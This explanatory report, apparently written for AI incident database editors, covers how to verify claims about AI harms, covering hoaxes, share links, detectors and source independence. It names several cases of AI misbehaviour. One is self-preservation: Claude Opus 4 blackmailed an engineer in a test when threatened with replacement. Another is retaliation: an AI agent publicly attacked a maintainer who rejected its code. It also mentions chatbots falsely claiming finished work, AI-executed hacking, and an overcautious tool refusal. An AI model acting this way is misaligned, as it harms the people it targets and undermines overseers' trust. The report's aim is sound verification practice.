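Fakes of this kind are easy to believe because real mistakes are common. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026), a machine-written AIM entry from April, reports that about 9 to 15% of the overviews were still incorrect or unsupported. That supports the general claim that Google's AI gives bad answers, but it doesn't show that any particular screenshot is authentic.

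### The fake ban notice from Claude

In 2026, a message that supposedly told a Claude user they had been "banned and reported to authorities" spread through a viral post on X. Anthropic said the message wasn't real, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic: Viral Claude “Banned and reported to authorities” message isn’t real*.

This denial also comes from the company, but outsiders have a better way to test it. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, so many people should have seen a real ban notice. An investigator could collect a few and compare their wording and layout with the disputed one. A mismatch wouldn't fully settle the matter, because a company can use several notices or change them, but it would be evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's press office.

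The ban figures also show that we can conclude little from the message being fake. Anthropic granted 42,000 of 398,000 appeals in the same period, so it does sometimes ban people and then reverse the ban. It also reports some users to the authorities. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*, from December 2026, describes how Anthropic gave the FBI the messages and data of a man who had threatened its headquarters in a conversation with Claude. South Korean police visited the man and found no dangerous materials.

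An editor should therefore reject the notice as evidence of a ban, but shouldn't record that Anthropic never bans or reports people by mistake, because a fake notice isn't evidence either way.

### The delivery-app whistleblower

On January 2, 2026, a Reddit user called Trowaway_whistleblow claimed in a post to be a software engineer at a large food delivery company. The user alleged that the company slowed down ordinary orders to make priority ones look fast, and that its software gave drivers a "desperation score" and stopped showing good offers to those who quickly accepted bad ones. The post received more than 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it drew over 36 million views on X.

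In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, Casey Newton, the technology newsletter's founder, describes how the hoax was exposed. Newton messaged the poster, who replied within nine minutes. The poster wanted to stay anonymous but sent a photo of what looked like an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next morning, an 18-page technical document marked "Confidential".

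The document fooled Newton at first because it was full of diagrams and formulas and looked like the AI papers Newton was used to reading. But it supported every accusation in the Reddit post, including ones unrelated to its supposed subject. It also proposed listening through drivers' phones for crying and arguments. The poster mentioned sending it to other reporters, which added to the pressure to publish.

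Newton then uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to images its AI makes. Gemini replied that Google AI had edited or generated most or all of the image. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the poster said goodbye and deleted their Signal account a few hours later. A former engineer at a ridesharing company read the document and found mistakes. The engineer explained that companies like Uber write up their experiments in narrow reports and don't put sinister plans for exploiting people in writing.

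The watermark result is a little weaker than it looks, because the poster had offered a badge with the name blurred out, and using Gemini to blur a real badge might give the same result. Uber's later confirmation that Uber Eats-branded badges don't exist makes the badge a clear fake. Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* quotes that confirmation from The Verge. Uber had an interest in saying this, but any former employee could contradict it if it were false.

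This hoax belongs to both kinds. An editor who relied on the post to record that Uber's algorithm underpays desperate drivers would be describing a hoax incident, while one who recorded that someone used AI-generated evidence to deceive reporters and the public could be describing a real one. An editor could rewrite the first record as the second, but would have to change the alleged deployer from the delivery company to the hoaxer.

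Exposing the hoax removed the evidence for these accusations, but it didn't show that every one was false. Uber and DoorDash both denied them, as Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) reports, and both had reason to. Newton notes that the post was believable partly because DoorDash had taken drivers' tips and Uber had built a secret tool for evading law enforcement.

The AIID usually works from news stories, but that would not have fully protected it in this case. Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, reports that some news outlets gave the accusations credibility before other journalists exposed them. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* points out that one such item at The Verge still included a question to readers about which company the post described, even after The Verge had reported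 that the post was probably a fraud.

### Verification step by step

Investigators have a fairly settled routine for checking online material. The best-known formal version is the Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, first published in 2020. It is meant to help investigators gather online evidence that courts will accept, and it divides verification into analysis of the source, the file's technical properties and the content. Bellingcat, an investigative group known for its work on the downing of Flight MH17 over Ukraine, teaches practical versions of the same checks.

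Both developed largely around photos and videos of physical events, such as air strikes. Some steps work much less well on chatbot output because it has no shadows, street signs or skyline to check.

Suppose that someone sends the AIID a screenshot in which a chatbot tells a diabetic user to stop taking insulin.

**The editor looks for the oldest public copy** by searching for the image and for distinctive phrases in it. This traces the item's history, or provenance, as far back as it is public. Early copies often contain context that later ones lack. In the Russian troll hoax, OpenAI found that one screenshot of the original post showed five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes, while posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. Most people therefore saw the message secondhand. But the oldest public copy can still be fake, and the image may have started in a private group chat.

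An account's earlier posts can show whether the poster has a habit of baiting people or a product to sell. A new account proves little, because real whistleblowers open new accounts too. Whether the poster works at the company matters a great deal for a leaked document, but less for a chatbot answer, since almost anyone could have received it.

The editor checks whether a screenshot fits its claimed date and place by comparing it with the product at that time, including the model's name, the buttons and the countries where it was available. If the screenshot shows a model that had not yet been released, that is strong evidence of a forgery. Matching details are only weak evidence that the screenshot is real, because a forger who alters a real conversation gets them right without trying.

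An image file's metadata can show when someone made the image and on what device, and there may be visible signs of editing. However, social media sites often strip the metadata. Anyone can also change a webpage's text with an ordinary browser's developer tools and then take a screenshot. Image forensics will find nothing wrong with that screenshot because the image itself hasn't been edited. Reading the text closely can be more useful, as with the invalid code in the troll message.

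The editor can contact the poster and ask for the full conversation, a share link and the account's settings, or for a video call in which the poster opens the conversation from their history. A refusal isn't proof of a hoax, especially when the conversation contains private information, such as details of someone's diabetes. The main benefit is often that the poster supplies more material to check, such as the badge that Newton tested.

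**Trying to reproduce the output** is the most natural check for a chatbot and the easiest to misread. Chatbots usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can give different answers. If the insulin answer appears with probability *p* on each try, the chance of missing it in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If an answer has a 1% chance of appearing on each try, 100 tries will miss it about 37% of the time, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

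As a rule of thumb, if *n* tries don't produce the answer, a rate above about 3/*n* is unlikely. On a popular product, even a rare answer may appear often. An answer that appears once in a million queries would appear 1,000 times a day on a service that handles a billion queries daily.

The calculation also assumes that the editor is testing the same system the poster used. The company may have updated the model or its hidden instructions since then, and the poster's location, settings or earlier conversations may have affected the reply. Developers can sometimes request a dated version of a model through a programming interface, but that version often lacks the consumer product's search tools and instructions.

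Reproducing an answer shows that the system can give it, but doesn't prove that the person who posted it received it. A reproduction can also come too late to be meaningful, because the system may by then be drawing on coverage of the incident. A few weeks after the glue episode, people found Google's AI recommending glue on pizza again, this time citing news coverage of the original mistake.

**The provider's server logs are worth seeking** because they can show what the user sent and what the model returned. Users can often download their own conversations, but they could edit the export before passing it on. The provider's copy is harder for the poster to alter, but the provider may have deleted it, may be unable to share it for privacy reasons, or may release only what helps its case. In the troll hoax, OpenAI used its internal records to connect the X account to a real OpenAI account,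 which no outsider could have done. Its finding cleared its models of the fake message but also revealed that someone had misused them, so it wasn't purely self-serving.

None of these steps would settle the insulin case on its own. If the poster reopened the conversation on a video call and the answer came up twice in 50 tries from a clean account, the editor could be fairly confident that the screenshot was authentic. With only the screenshot and the company's denial, the AIID would do better to leave the case out until more evidence turned up.

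### Can someone fake a share link?

Many chatbots let a user create a share link, which opens a public copy of the conversation on the provider's own website. These links are better evidence than screenshots. Researchers have begun to use them in bulk, so it matters how much better they are.

For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X as share links and screenshots. From these they identified 698 incidents related to scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Their automated screening of posts affects the count but doesn't test whether the transcripts are authentic. They write that share links "cannot be doctored or faked" and therefore provide highly reliable evidence.

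A transcript page on the provider's server is mostly reliable in the narrow sense that the user can't rewrite the chatbot's words there, as they could in their own browser. The reader should check that the web address belongs to the provider, since a copycat site is easy to make. A security flaw could also, in principle, let someone alter a page. Neither a copycat site nor a security flaw seems a likely explanation for most odd transcripts.

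Hidden instructions are a more serious problem. ChatGPT users, for example, can set custom instructions that influence every conversation but don't appear on the shared page. A user could tell the chatbot to claim that it has finished tasks when it hasn't, then open a new conversation and ask for help with a spreadsheet. The shared page would show an ordinary request followed by a false claim that the work was done. If memory is turned on, earlier conversations can have a similar effect.

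Hidden instructions matter particularly in reports of scheming. If a user secretly asked the model to lie, the model was following instructions, so the transcript would be genuine but the apparent misalignment would be staged.

Selective sharing can mislead readers without any hidden instructions. A user can ask the same question 200 times and share a link to the one alarming answer. The link would be authentic and acceptable evidence that the model can misbehave this way, but readers would have no idea how rarely it does.

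Criminals have used genuine links to deceive people. In December 2025, the security firm Huntress described shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations that appeared to offer help with a Mac but contained a command that installed malware. The links were convincing because they led to the real ChatGPT and Grok websites.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues also make a fair case for screenshots. Much of the worrying behavior comes from AI agents that work in a command line or a programming tool, where there may be no share link. Excluding screenshots would exclude many of those incidents. The main forms of evidence compare roughly as follows:

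| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | What the poster claims was on the screen | The poster can change the page first or crop out the prompt |
| Screen recording | The same, with more context if the poster reloads the page and scrolls through the whole conversation | The poster can record an imitation of the site or start recording after the setup |
| Share link | That the provider's system holds this conversation | Hidden instructions and repeated tries don't show, and the user can delete the link |
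| Server log | What the system received and returned, and usually when | The provider controls access and has a stake in the result |

An editor who has only a share link can run the visible prompts from a clean account to help check whether hidden instructions caused the behavior. If the behavior comes up regularly, hidden instructions aren't needed to explain it. If it never does, the editor should ask the poster to show their settings before describing the behavior as the chatbot's own.

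### How reliable are AI-content detectors?

Software that claims to recognize AI-written text can give conflicting results, so it is not a reliable substitute for these other checks. The Verge ran the 586-word Reddit post from the delivery-app hoax through several detectors and chatbots, and Slashdot quotes the results. The detectors Copyleaks, GPTZero and Pangram and the chatbots Gemini and Claude rated the post as likely AI-generated. ZeroGPT and QuillBot classified it as human-written, and ChatGPT's answer was inconclusive.

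The seven results split five to two, but they don't deserve equal weight. Two of the five in the majority came from Gemini and Claude, general chatbots whose answers were guesses based on style. They had no record of what they or other models had written for other people. The five dedicated detectors split three to two.

AI-text detectors vary a lot in quality. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023, after reporting that it caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. That year, Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of about 61% of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. This is especially concerning for a database that takes reports from all over the world. Newer tools can be much better. In 2025, the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that one detector, Pangram, made almost no errors in either direction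 in their tests, though the models people use have changed since then.

Even a fairly good detector can mislead when few items are AI-written. Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 submitted posts, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It will correctly flag 45 posts and wrongly flag about 48, so more than half of its flags will be wrong.

A watermark check like the one Newton used looks for the SynthID mark, which Google's software adds when it makes an image. A match is much stronger evidence that an image is AI-generated than a guess based on its style. A negative result is only weak evidence that the image is authentic, because it may come from a tool that doesn't add the mark.

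Jones credits AI detectors and communications with Uber for revealing the scheme. Newton credits the watermark, the poster's behavior and the engineer's reading, and gives text detectors no role. Newton's account is more useful to an editor because each of those checks addressed whether the evidence was real. A text detector can at best indicate who or what chose the words. As some Slashdot readers pointed out, a real whistleblower might well ask a chatbot to rewrite a complaint so that colleagues wouldn't recognize the style.

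## Independent confirmation when many reports rest on one source

In June 2023, news sites around the world reported that an American military drone had attacked its operator in a simulation. Dozens of articles relied on a few sentences in a talk by one officer, who soon retracted the claim.

Two sources are independent if neither got its information from the other and they didn't both get it from a third. Rival newspapers that rewrote the same press release are not independent. Two passengers who each saw their robotaxi crash may well be independent if they haven't discussed it.

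Atherton and McGregor tell editors to check whether a source is independent, by which they mainly mean whether it has a stake in what it reports. Editors also have to check where the source got its information, because a journalist with no stake may still have copied everything from the developer.

### What a copy is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds that the claim is true before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

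Suppose there is a rumor that a hospital's AI triage tool sent home a patient who was having a heart attack. An editor gives it a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. Then a nurse from the ward says it happened. The editor thinks the nurse would say so 60% of the time if the rumor were true and 6% of the time if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 10. The odds become 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%.

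What the editor should believe next depends on what kind of evidence arrives:

| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The first nurse alone | 10 | 53% |
| Plus ten articles that repeat the nurse's statement unchecked | 10 | 53% |
| Plus ten articles whose reporters each made a weak check | 18 | 66% |
| Plus a second nurse who is prone to some of the same mistakes | 12 | 56% |
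| Plus a second nurse who is fully independent | 100 | 92% |

The newspapers would have printed the statement whether or not it was true, so each unchecked article has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. An editor who mistook the articles for ten more witnesses would multiply the odds by 10 for each article and reach about 11 billion to one.

Most newsrooms do check a little. The third row is based on the assumption that each would print a true statement 90% of the time and a false one 85% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 per article. Ten such articles together still add much less evidence than one more good witness. Even this calculation overstates their value, because the ten reporters would probably all call the same hospital press office.

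The fourth row assumes that half of each nurse's 6% error rate comes from something that would mislead them both, such as a wrong entry in the patient's chart. The chance that both are wrong is then about 3.1%, compared with 0.36% for independent witnesses. The second nurse is a separate person who was there, but adds much less confirmation than an independent witness would.

Nobody can measure these percentages for a real incident, and an editor shouldn't pretend to. The ranking is still useful, and so is routinely asking what could have made both sources wrong at once.

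### The drone that "killed" its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference held in London on May 23–24, 2023. The conference had nearly 70 speakers. The society published a summary by two of its editors, Robinson and Bridgewater, titled *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. It covered Hamilton's talk under the question of whether Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, was already here.

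According to the summary, Hamilton described a simulated test in which a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each strike. The drone killed the operator because refusals kept it from earning points. After the trainers penalized it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. The summary quotes Hamilton as saying, "We were training it in simulation".

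Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* took the story to a much larger audience on June 1. The article now ends with three dated notes, which give the order of events:

- June 1, 8:37 PM: Vice put quotation marks around "kills" and "killed" and stressed that no actual person had died.
- June 2, 12:55 AM: Vice changed the story and headline because the Air Force denied running any such simulation.
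- June 2, 7:30 AM: Vice changed them again after the society passed on a statement that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military.

The sequence took less than 11 hours. By then other outlets had copied the early versions. Slashdot's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator In USAF Simulated Test* still shows Vice's opening sentence without the quotation marks.

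SEE Check's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* (2023) followed the story through the Balkans, where dozens of outlets ran it. The source they cited most often was *The Guardian*, which had relied on the society's summary. Put together, the sources form a tree:

- Hamilton's remark in London
  - The society's summary
    - Vice
      - Slashdot
    - *The Guardian*
      - Radio Television of Serbia and many other Balkan outlets
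- The Air Force's denial, from the spokesperson Ann Stefanek
  - Insider, Vice, The War Zone, Defense News and Full Fact
- Hamilton's correction, through the society
  - Updated news stories and several fact-checks

Details changed as outlets repeated the story. Some of the Balkan headlines left out the simulation and reported that a drone had killed its operator. Radio Television of Serbia mentioned the simulation but wrote that Hamilton had made the remarks "on his blog", when the blog was the society's. A reader would have concluded that Hamilton had written the claim himself, which would be considerably better evidence than someone else's notes of a talk.

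Mistakes like this one can help an editor draw the tree of sources. If two articles share an unusual error, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third. Identical quotations, with no new ones, are weaker evidence of copying. An article that adds its own reporting, such as a call to the test unit, has at least one separate source.

The denial also came from a single source, a press office, however many outlets printed it. Stefanek gave nearly the same words to The War Zone, for *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...*, and to Full Fact, for *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). The War Zone pointed out at the time that headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Hamilton worked.

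Hamilton's correction largely fills that gap, since the commander of a test group at Eglin would know whether the simulation took place. But Hamilton and Stefanek had the same employer, which had already issued its denial when the correction appeared. Channel 4 News' *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, ‘Kills’ Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* treats the two statements as strong evidence that the simulation never took place. They are fairly strong evidence, but weaker than two statements from unconnected people.

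Stefanek's and Hamilton's explanations don't quite agree. Stefanek said that Hamilton's comments "were taken out of context", which puts the blame on whoever reported them, while Hamilton admitted to misspeaking. Later that month an Air Force spokesperson was still referring to "inaccurate reporting", according to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023). By Hamilton's own account, the early reports of his remark were roughly accurate. His correction is the best evidence that the quotation was authentic, because he would have had no reason to apologize for words that someone else had made up.

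There are other reasons to believe the correction. A simulated drone can attack its operator only if a programmer has included the operator in the simulated world as a possible target, which would be an odd thing to do by accident. Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that learning systems do find loopholes in their scoring, but rarely by understanding that a person controls them and attacking that person. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause *Tetris* just before it lost.

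The fact-checkers had the same two statements as evidence but phrased their verdicts differently. Full Fact said it couldn't verify which simulations the Air Force had run, and that there was no evidence the incident had occurred as first described. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*, rated the claim "False". Full Fact's wording fits the evidence better, although both verdicts support the practical conclusion that the remark was authentic and the event almost certainly never happened.

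Several of the first reporters tried to check the story. *The Guardian* asked the society and the Air Force for comment but had no reply when it published. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, a Defense News report in Air Force Times, says the test wing told its reporters on the Thursday that Hamilton was unavailable. An editor at an incident database has no deadline and could have waited until Friday.

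Searches of the AIID, AIM and AIAAIC turned up no record of the drone story.

Incident 121 in the AI Incident Database, which has four reports attached, concerns the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone that may have attacked fighters in Libya in 2020 without human control. The *New York Times* article attributes the claim to experts working for the UN, whose report spent only a few sentences on the drone and didn't say outright that it had killed anyone. The *Times* headline says the drone "may have acted on its own", while the iAfrikan article opens by saying "it has been revealed" that the drone could identify and attack people.

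Incident 1701, by contrast, has one report. According to the AI Incident Database's *United States Military* page, a US military analyst reportedly used a chatbot that mistook a Chinese ship's cargo for nuclear-weapons parts, and aircraft were in the air before officials rechecked the finding. A reader who goes by the number of reports would trust Incident 121 more. That could be a mistake, because one reporter who spoke to three officials has more independent sources than four reporters who read the same UN document. Displaying the number of independent sources would be more useful, but an editor would have to read every article to count them.

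### When a test becomes an event

As the drone story spread, a thought experiment became a simulation, and in some headlines the simulation became a real killing. Mistaking a test for a real event is common with AI because developers now publish alarming test results as warnings.

In May 2025, for example, Anthropic described a safety test in which its model Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. The model read invented emails revealing that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs, the model threatened to expose the affair, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options.

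TechCrunch's headline said that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The article explained that the company and the engineer were fictional, but anyone who saw only the headline would reasonably have thought that Anthropic's staff were being blackmailed.

Atherton and McGregor exclude both stories by default, because their presumptive exclusions cover thought experiments and speculative scenarios without an event, as well as model errors that stay inside testing and have no consequential use. Hamilton's story would have stayed out of the incident collection even if the first version had been right, because a simulated operator can't be harmed. An editor who believed one of the "killed its operator" headlines would have had no reason to apply either exclusion, so it matters to trace such a story to its origin before classifying it.

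AIM makes a comparable distinction with its hazard category. In July 2026 it listed a live-fire test in California in which an AI-enabled drone found a digital target and launched a missile under human supervision. According to the machine-written explanation in OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026), the test caused no actual harm. The summary refers to future risks.

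A test can still qualify as an incident if it harms, or nearly harms, someone in the real world, which is why Atherton and McGregor call their exclusions presumptions. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 was a test vehicle on a public road. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police came from a model inventing practice tasks, but it reached a real police force.

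### Who is in a position to confirm an incident?

Once an editor has traced a story to its root, the next step is to look for a second root. The candidates differ in what they can see and in what they would like to be true:

| Who | Access | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | The harm, and their own side of any exchange with the system | May want compensation or attention, or may be too embarrassed to speak |
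| Deployer | How staff used the system, who approved its output, and local records | Faces claims from customers and may prefer to blame the developer |
| Developer | The model version, server logs, and similar cases among other users | Wants to protect the product, or to show how powerful it is |
| Court | Evidence that the parties submit or that it orders them to produce | Little stake in the result, but the case may settle before it finds anything |
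| Regulator | Records and inspections that it can often demand by law | May have approved the system earlier and have that decision to defend |
| Outside investigator | Public material, leaks, and whatever the company agrees to show | Gains from a striking finding and may depend on the company for access |

An official source can seem authoritative even when it knows little firsthand. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and then dragged them about 20 feet. Cruise's first report to the federal road-safety regulator left out the dragging, and until investigators looked further, the regulator's file contained only what Cruise had told it. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

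Confirmation is usually most convincing when two parties with separate knowledge and opposing interests agree. If a patient says that a chatbot told them to stop taking insulin, and the developer finds the answer in its logs and admits it, there is little left to dispute. If the developer denies it, an editor has two conflicting accounts and needs a court, a regulator or an investigator who can obtain the logs.

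Atherton and McGregor write that a primary source can be "authoritative about what an institution said or did" while protecting that institution from blame. They suggest pairing such a document with independent journalism. This works only if the journalist has found something out rather than just summarized the document.

### When the developer is the only witness

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. It said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It also said that a small number of the attempted break-ins had succeeded and that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. News organizations around the world covered the report, but nearly everything they knew about the attack came from Anthropic.

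Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check. Reports on hacking campaigns normally include indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, which other organizations can look for in their own systems. Anthropic's had none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, took this as a sign that the company didn't want to be called out. BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked for technical details and reported that it got no answer.

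Anthropic's case rests mostly on what the company says it did privately. According to its report, it banned the accounts, notified affected organizations and coordinated with the authorities during a ten-day investigation. It says it published the case so that others could improve their defenses. Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified about the campaign to a US House committee that December. Lying to Congress is a crime, so his testimony makes the account somewhat more credible, but he works for the company that published the report and presumably relied on the same logs.

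Anthropic had reasons both to withhold the story and to publish it. Admitting that spies used its product was embarrassing, and people tend to believe embarrassing admissions. But the story also advertised how capable Claude was and supported Anthropic's case for regulating AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the company was scaring people to get rules that would hurt open models. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including login details that didn't work. These details count in the report's favor because they make Claude look less capable.

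The critics were right that the report was hard to check, but indicators of compromise would have solved only part of the problem. These indicators could have helped outsiders confirm that the attacks took place, but not how much of the work the AI did, which was the new and important claim. The evidence for that is in Anthropic's logs. A victim could confirm a break-in but would probably not know whether a person or a model had issued the commands. Checking the claim would require an outside investigator with access to the logs and permission to publish.

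The announcement also contained at least one mistake, first saying that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is at least hundreds of times slower. Any article that had repeated the original figure was also wrong.

It seems very likely that the campaign happened. Inventing it would have been reckless for a company that claimed to have notified the victims and the authorities, since any of them could have exposed the lie. The figure of 80 to 90% deserves less confidence, because it is the company's own estimate and outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Models have since become much better at hacking, which makes the claim sound less far-fetched than it did in 2025, but that is evidence about later models, not the one used in the campaign.

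An incident record could reflect these differences by stating as fact that Anthropic disclosed the campaign, using "reportedly" for the hackers' use of Claude Code, and attributing both the link to the Chinese state and the AI's share of the work to Anthropic by name. Even if the editor attaches twenty articles about the campaign, the editor should treat them as one source unless one of them quotes a victim, an agency or another security firm with its own evidence.

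## Corrected, retracted and reversed reports

Anthropic corrected the request rate in its espionage report and left the rest unchanged. Publishers sometimes retract whole articles, but the events in them may still have happened. A publisher may retract an article because of how a reporter produced it, without doubting the event itself.

Five different things can happen to a source after an editor has relied on it:

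| Change | What happens | What it implies about the event |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The publisher changes one part and stands by the rest | The old detail was wrong. The event is in doubt only if it depended on that detail |
| Update | The publisher adds material without admitting a mistake | Nothing, unless the new material contradicts the old |
| Retraction | The publisher or author tells readers not to rely on the piece | The piece no longer counts as evidence. Whether the event is in doubt depends on the reason |
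| Unexplained removal | The page disappears without a notice | Very little, because the reason is unknown |
| Reversal by later evidence | Someone shows that an essential claim was wrong, though the article may stay online unchanged | The event, or AI's part in it, probably didn't happen as described |

Even a correction can remove the basis for an alleged incident, as when The New York Times withdrew its report of the Golden Gate Bridge answer but stood by the rest of its article.

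A retraction normally removes only the support that the article provided. For example, the rumor about the hospital's triage tool stood at odds of 10 to 9, or 53%, after the first nurse's statement. If an independent newspaper investigation multiplies the odds by 5, they rise to 50 to 9, or about 85%. If the newspaper then retracts its article because the reporter made up quotations, the editor should drop the factor of 5 and return to 53%. If the article had only repeated the nurse's statement, its factor was already 1 and the retraction changes nothing. The probability should fall below 53% only if the retraction reveals evidence against the event, such as hospital records showing that no such patient came in.

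### An AI agent attacks a software maintainer

Matplotlib is a free charting library for the programming language Python. Volunteers maintain it, and people download it about 130 million times a month, according to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib's code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that gives a language model a personality file and lets it act online with little supervision.

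The proposal replaced one function with faster alternatives. According to the agent's own log, Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), the agent ran a script that replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files, and the automatic tests failed almost immediately afterwards.

Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the request. Matplotlib requires that a human understand any new code, and Shambaugh had written up this task as practice for beginners. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh by name of prejudice, insecurity and "gatekeeping". The agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for personal information. It later posted an apology.

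On February 12, Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, linked to Shambaugh's account of the attack. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published its own article the next day and reported in the headline that an agent had "published a hit piece on someone by name".

### What Ars Technica retracted

The Ars article contained quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. Ars took it down within hours, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, which reported an error page at the address on Sunday. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) dates the removal to two days after publication, but that is when the explanation appeared. The removal therefore went largely unexplained for most of a weekend. Anyone who saw the startling claim about AI and followed a link on Saturday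 would have found the page missing, and could easily have decided that the attack was made up.

On Sunday, February 15, Ars editor-in-chief Ken Fisher published a notice saying that an AI tool had generated the quotations and that Ars had attributed them to "a source who did not say them". He apologized to Shambaugh by name and, in the passages that 404 Media quotes, did not dispute anything about the agent or its post. The apology, the headline and Shambaugh's own complaint about the misquotations make clear that the retracted article was about this event.

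Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, took responsibility. Edwards was ill with a fever and had tried to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog with an experimental tool based on Claude Code. The tool refused, apparently because the blog post described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, got a paraphrase, and used it as a quotation without checking it against the original. Ars later fired Edwards, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*.

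Before Edwards explained this, Shambaugh had guessed that the blog, which blocks AI scrapers, was inaccessible to a chatbot and that the chatbot had invented something plausible instead. The guess was sensible, but if Edwards is right, it was wrong, and an editor who had recorded it as fact would have needed to correct that too.

Ars also left a shorter message in place of the article, saying the story "did not meet our standards", which didn't explain what was wrong. Shambaugh asked Ars to restore the full text and state the specific reason, so that people wouldn't think the problem was with the underlying facts, as some readers already did.

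Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* points out that newsrooms generally update a flawed story rather than delete it. Ars could have done that here, since the real quotations were one click away. But invented quotations give readers a reason to distrust the rest of an article, and on Friday afternoon Ars didn't yet know how far the problem went. It was defensible to pull the story for the weekend, but less so to leave up a permanent message that doesn't explain why it was removed.

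### What survives without the Ars article

Ars never contacted Shambaugh and based its account of the attack on the blog, so its article added little evidence. Other reports don't depend on the article. The Register covered the attack in a story that the AIID stores as *Report 6913* (2026), and Mossdorf covered it for the German site heise in *WTF*. The Register says Shambaugh closed the request on Tuesday, while Mossdorf implies it was Wednesday, perhaps because of the time difference.

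| Claim | Evidence apart from Ars | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The account proposed code and Shambaugh closed the request | The public GitHub thread and the agent's log | Established |
| The account's website then published the attack | The post itself, which Shambaugh and 404 Media both quote | Established |
| An AI agent wrote the post | Round-the-clock activity, the speed and style of the posts, and the operator's account | Very likely |
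| Nobody told the agent to do it | The operator's denial and the agent's own comments | Unsettled |
| The post hurt Shambaugh's reputation | Shambaugh's estimate that about a quarter of the online comments sided with the agent | Plausible, but one person's impression |

The fourth claim is the most disputed. Shambaugh collected the account's GitHub activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, publishing the attack about eight hours in. A person typing would have had to sleep during that time, but someone could still have sent the agent an instruction.

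The operator then came forward anonymously. In a statement Shambaugh published, the operator described the agent as a social experiment and claimed to have supervised it with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". One sentence reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that the operator left out "not", and Shambaugh treats the statement as a denial. A database that stores the statement should still keep the original wording, because correcting it would mean deciding what an anonymous witness meant to say.

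Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are personal estimates by the person the post attacked, but Shambaugh lists the evidence for each possibility, including that nobody can verify the operator's story. 404 Media, writing before the operator appeared, thought there was no way to know.

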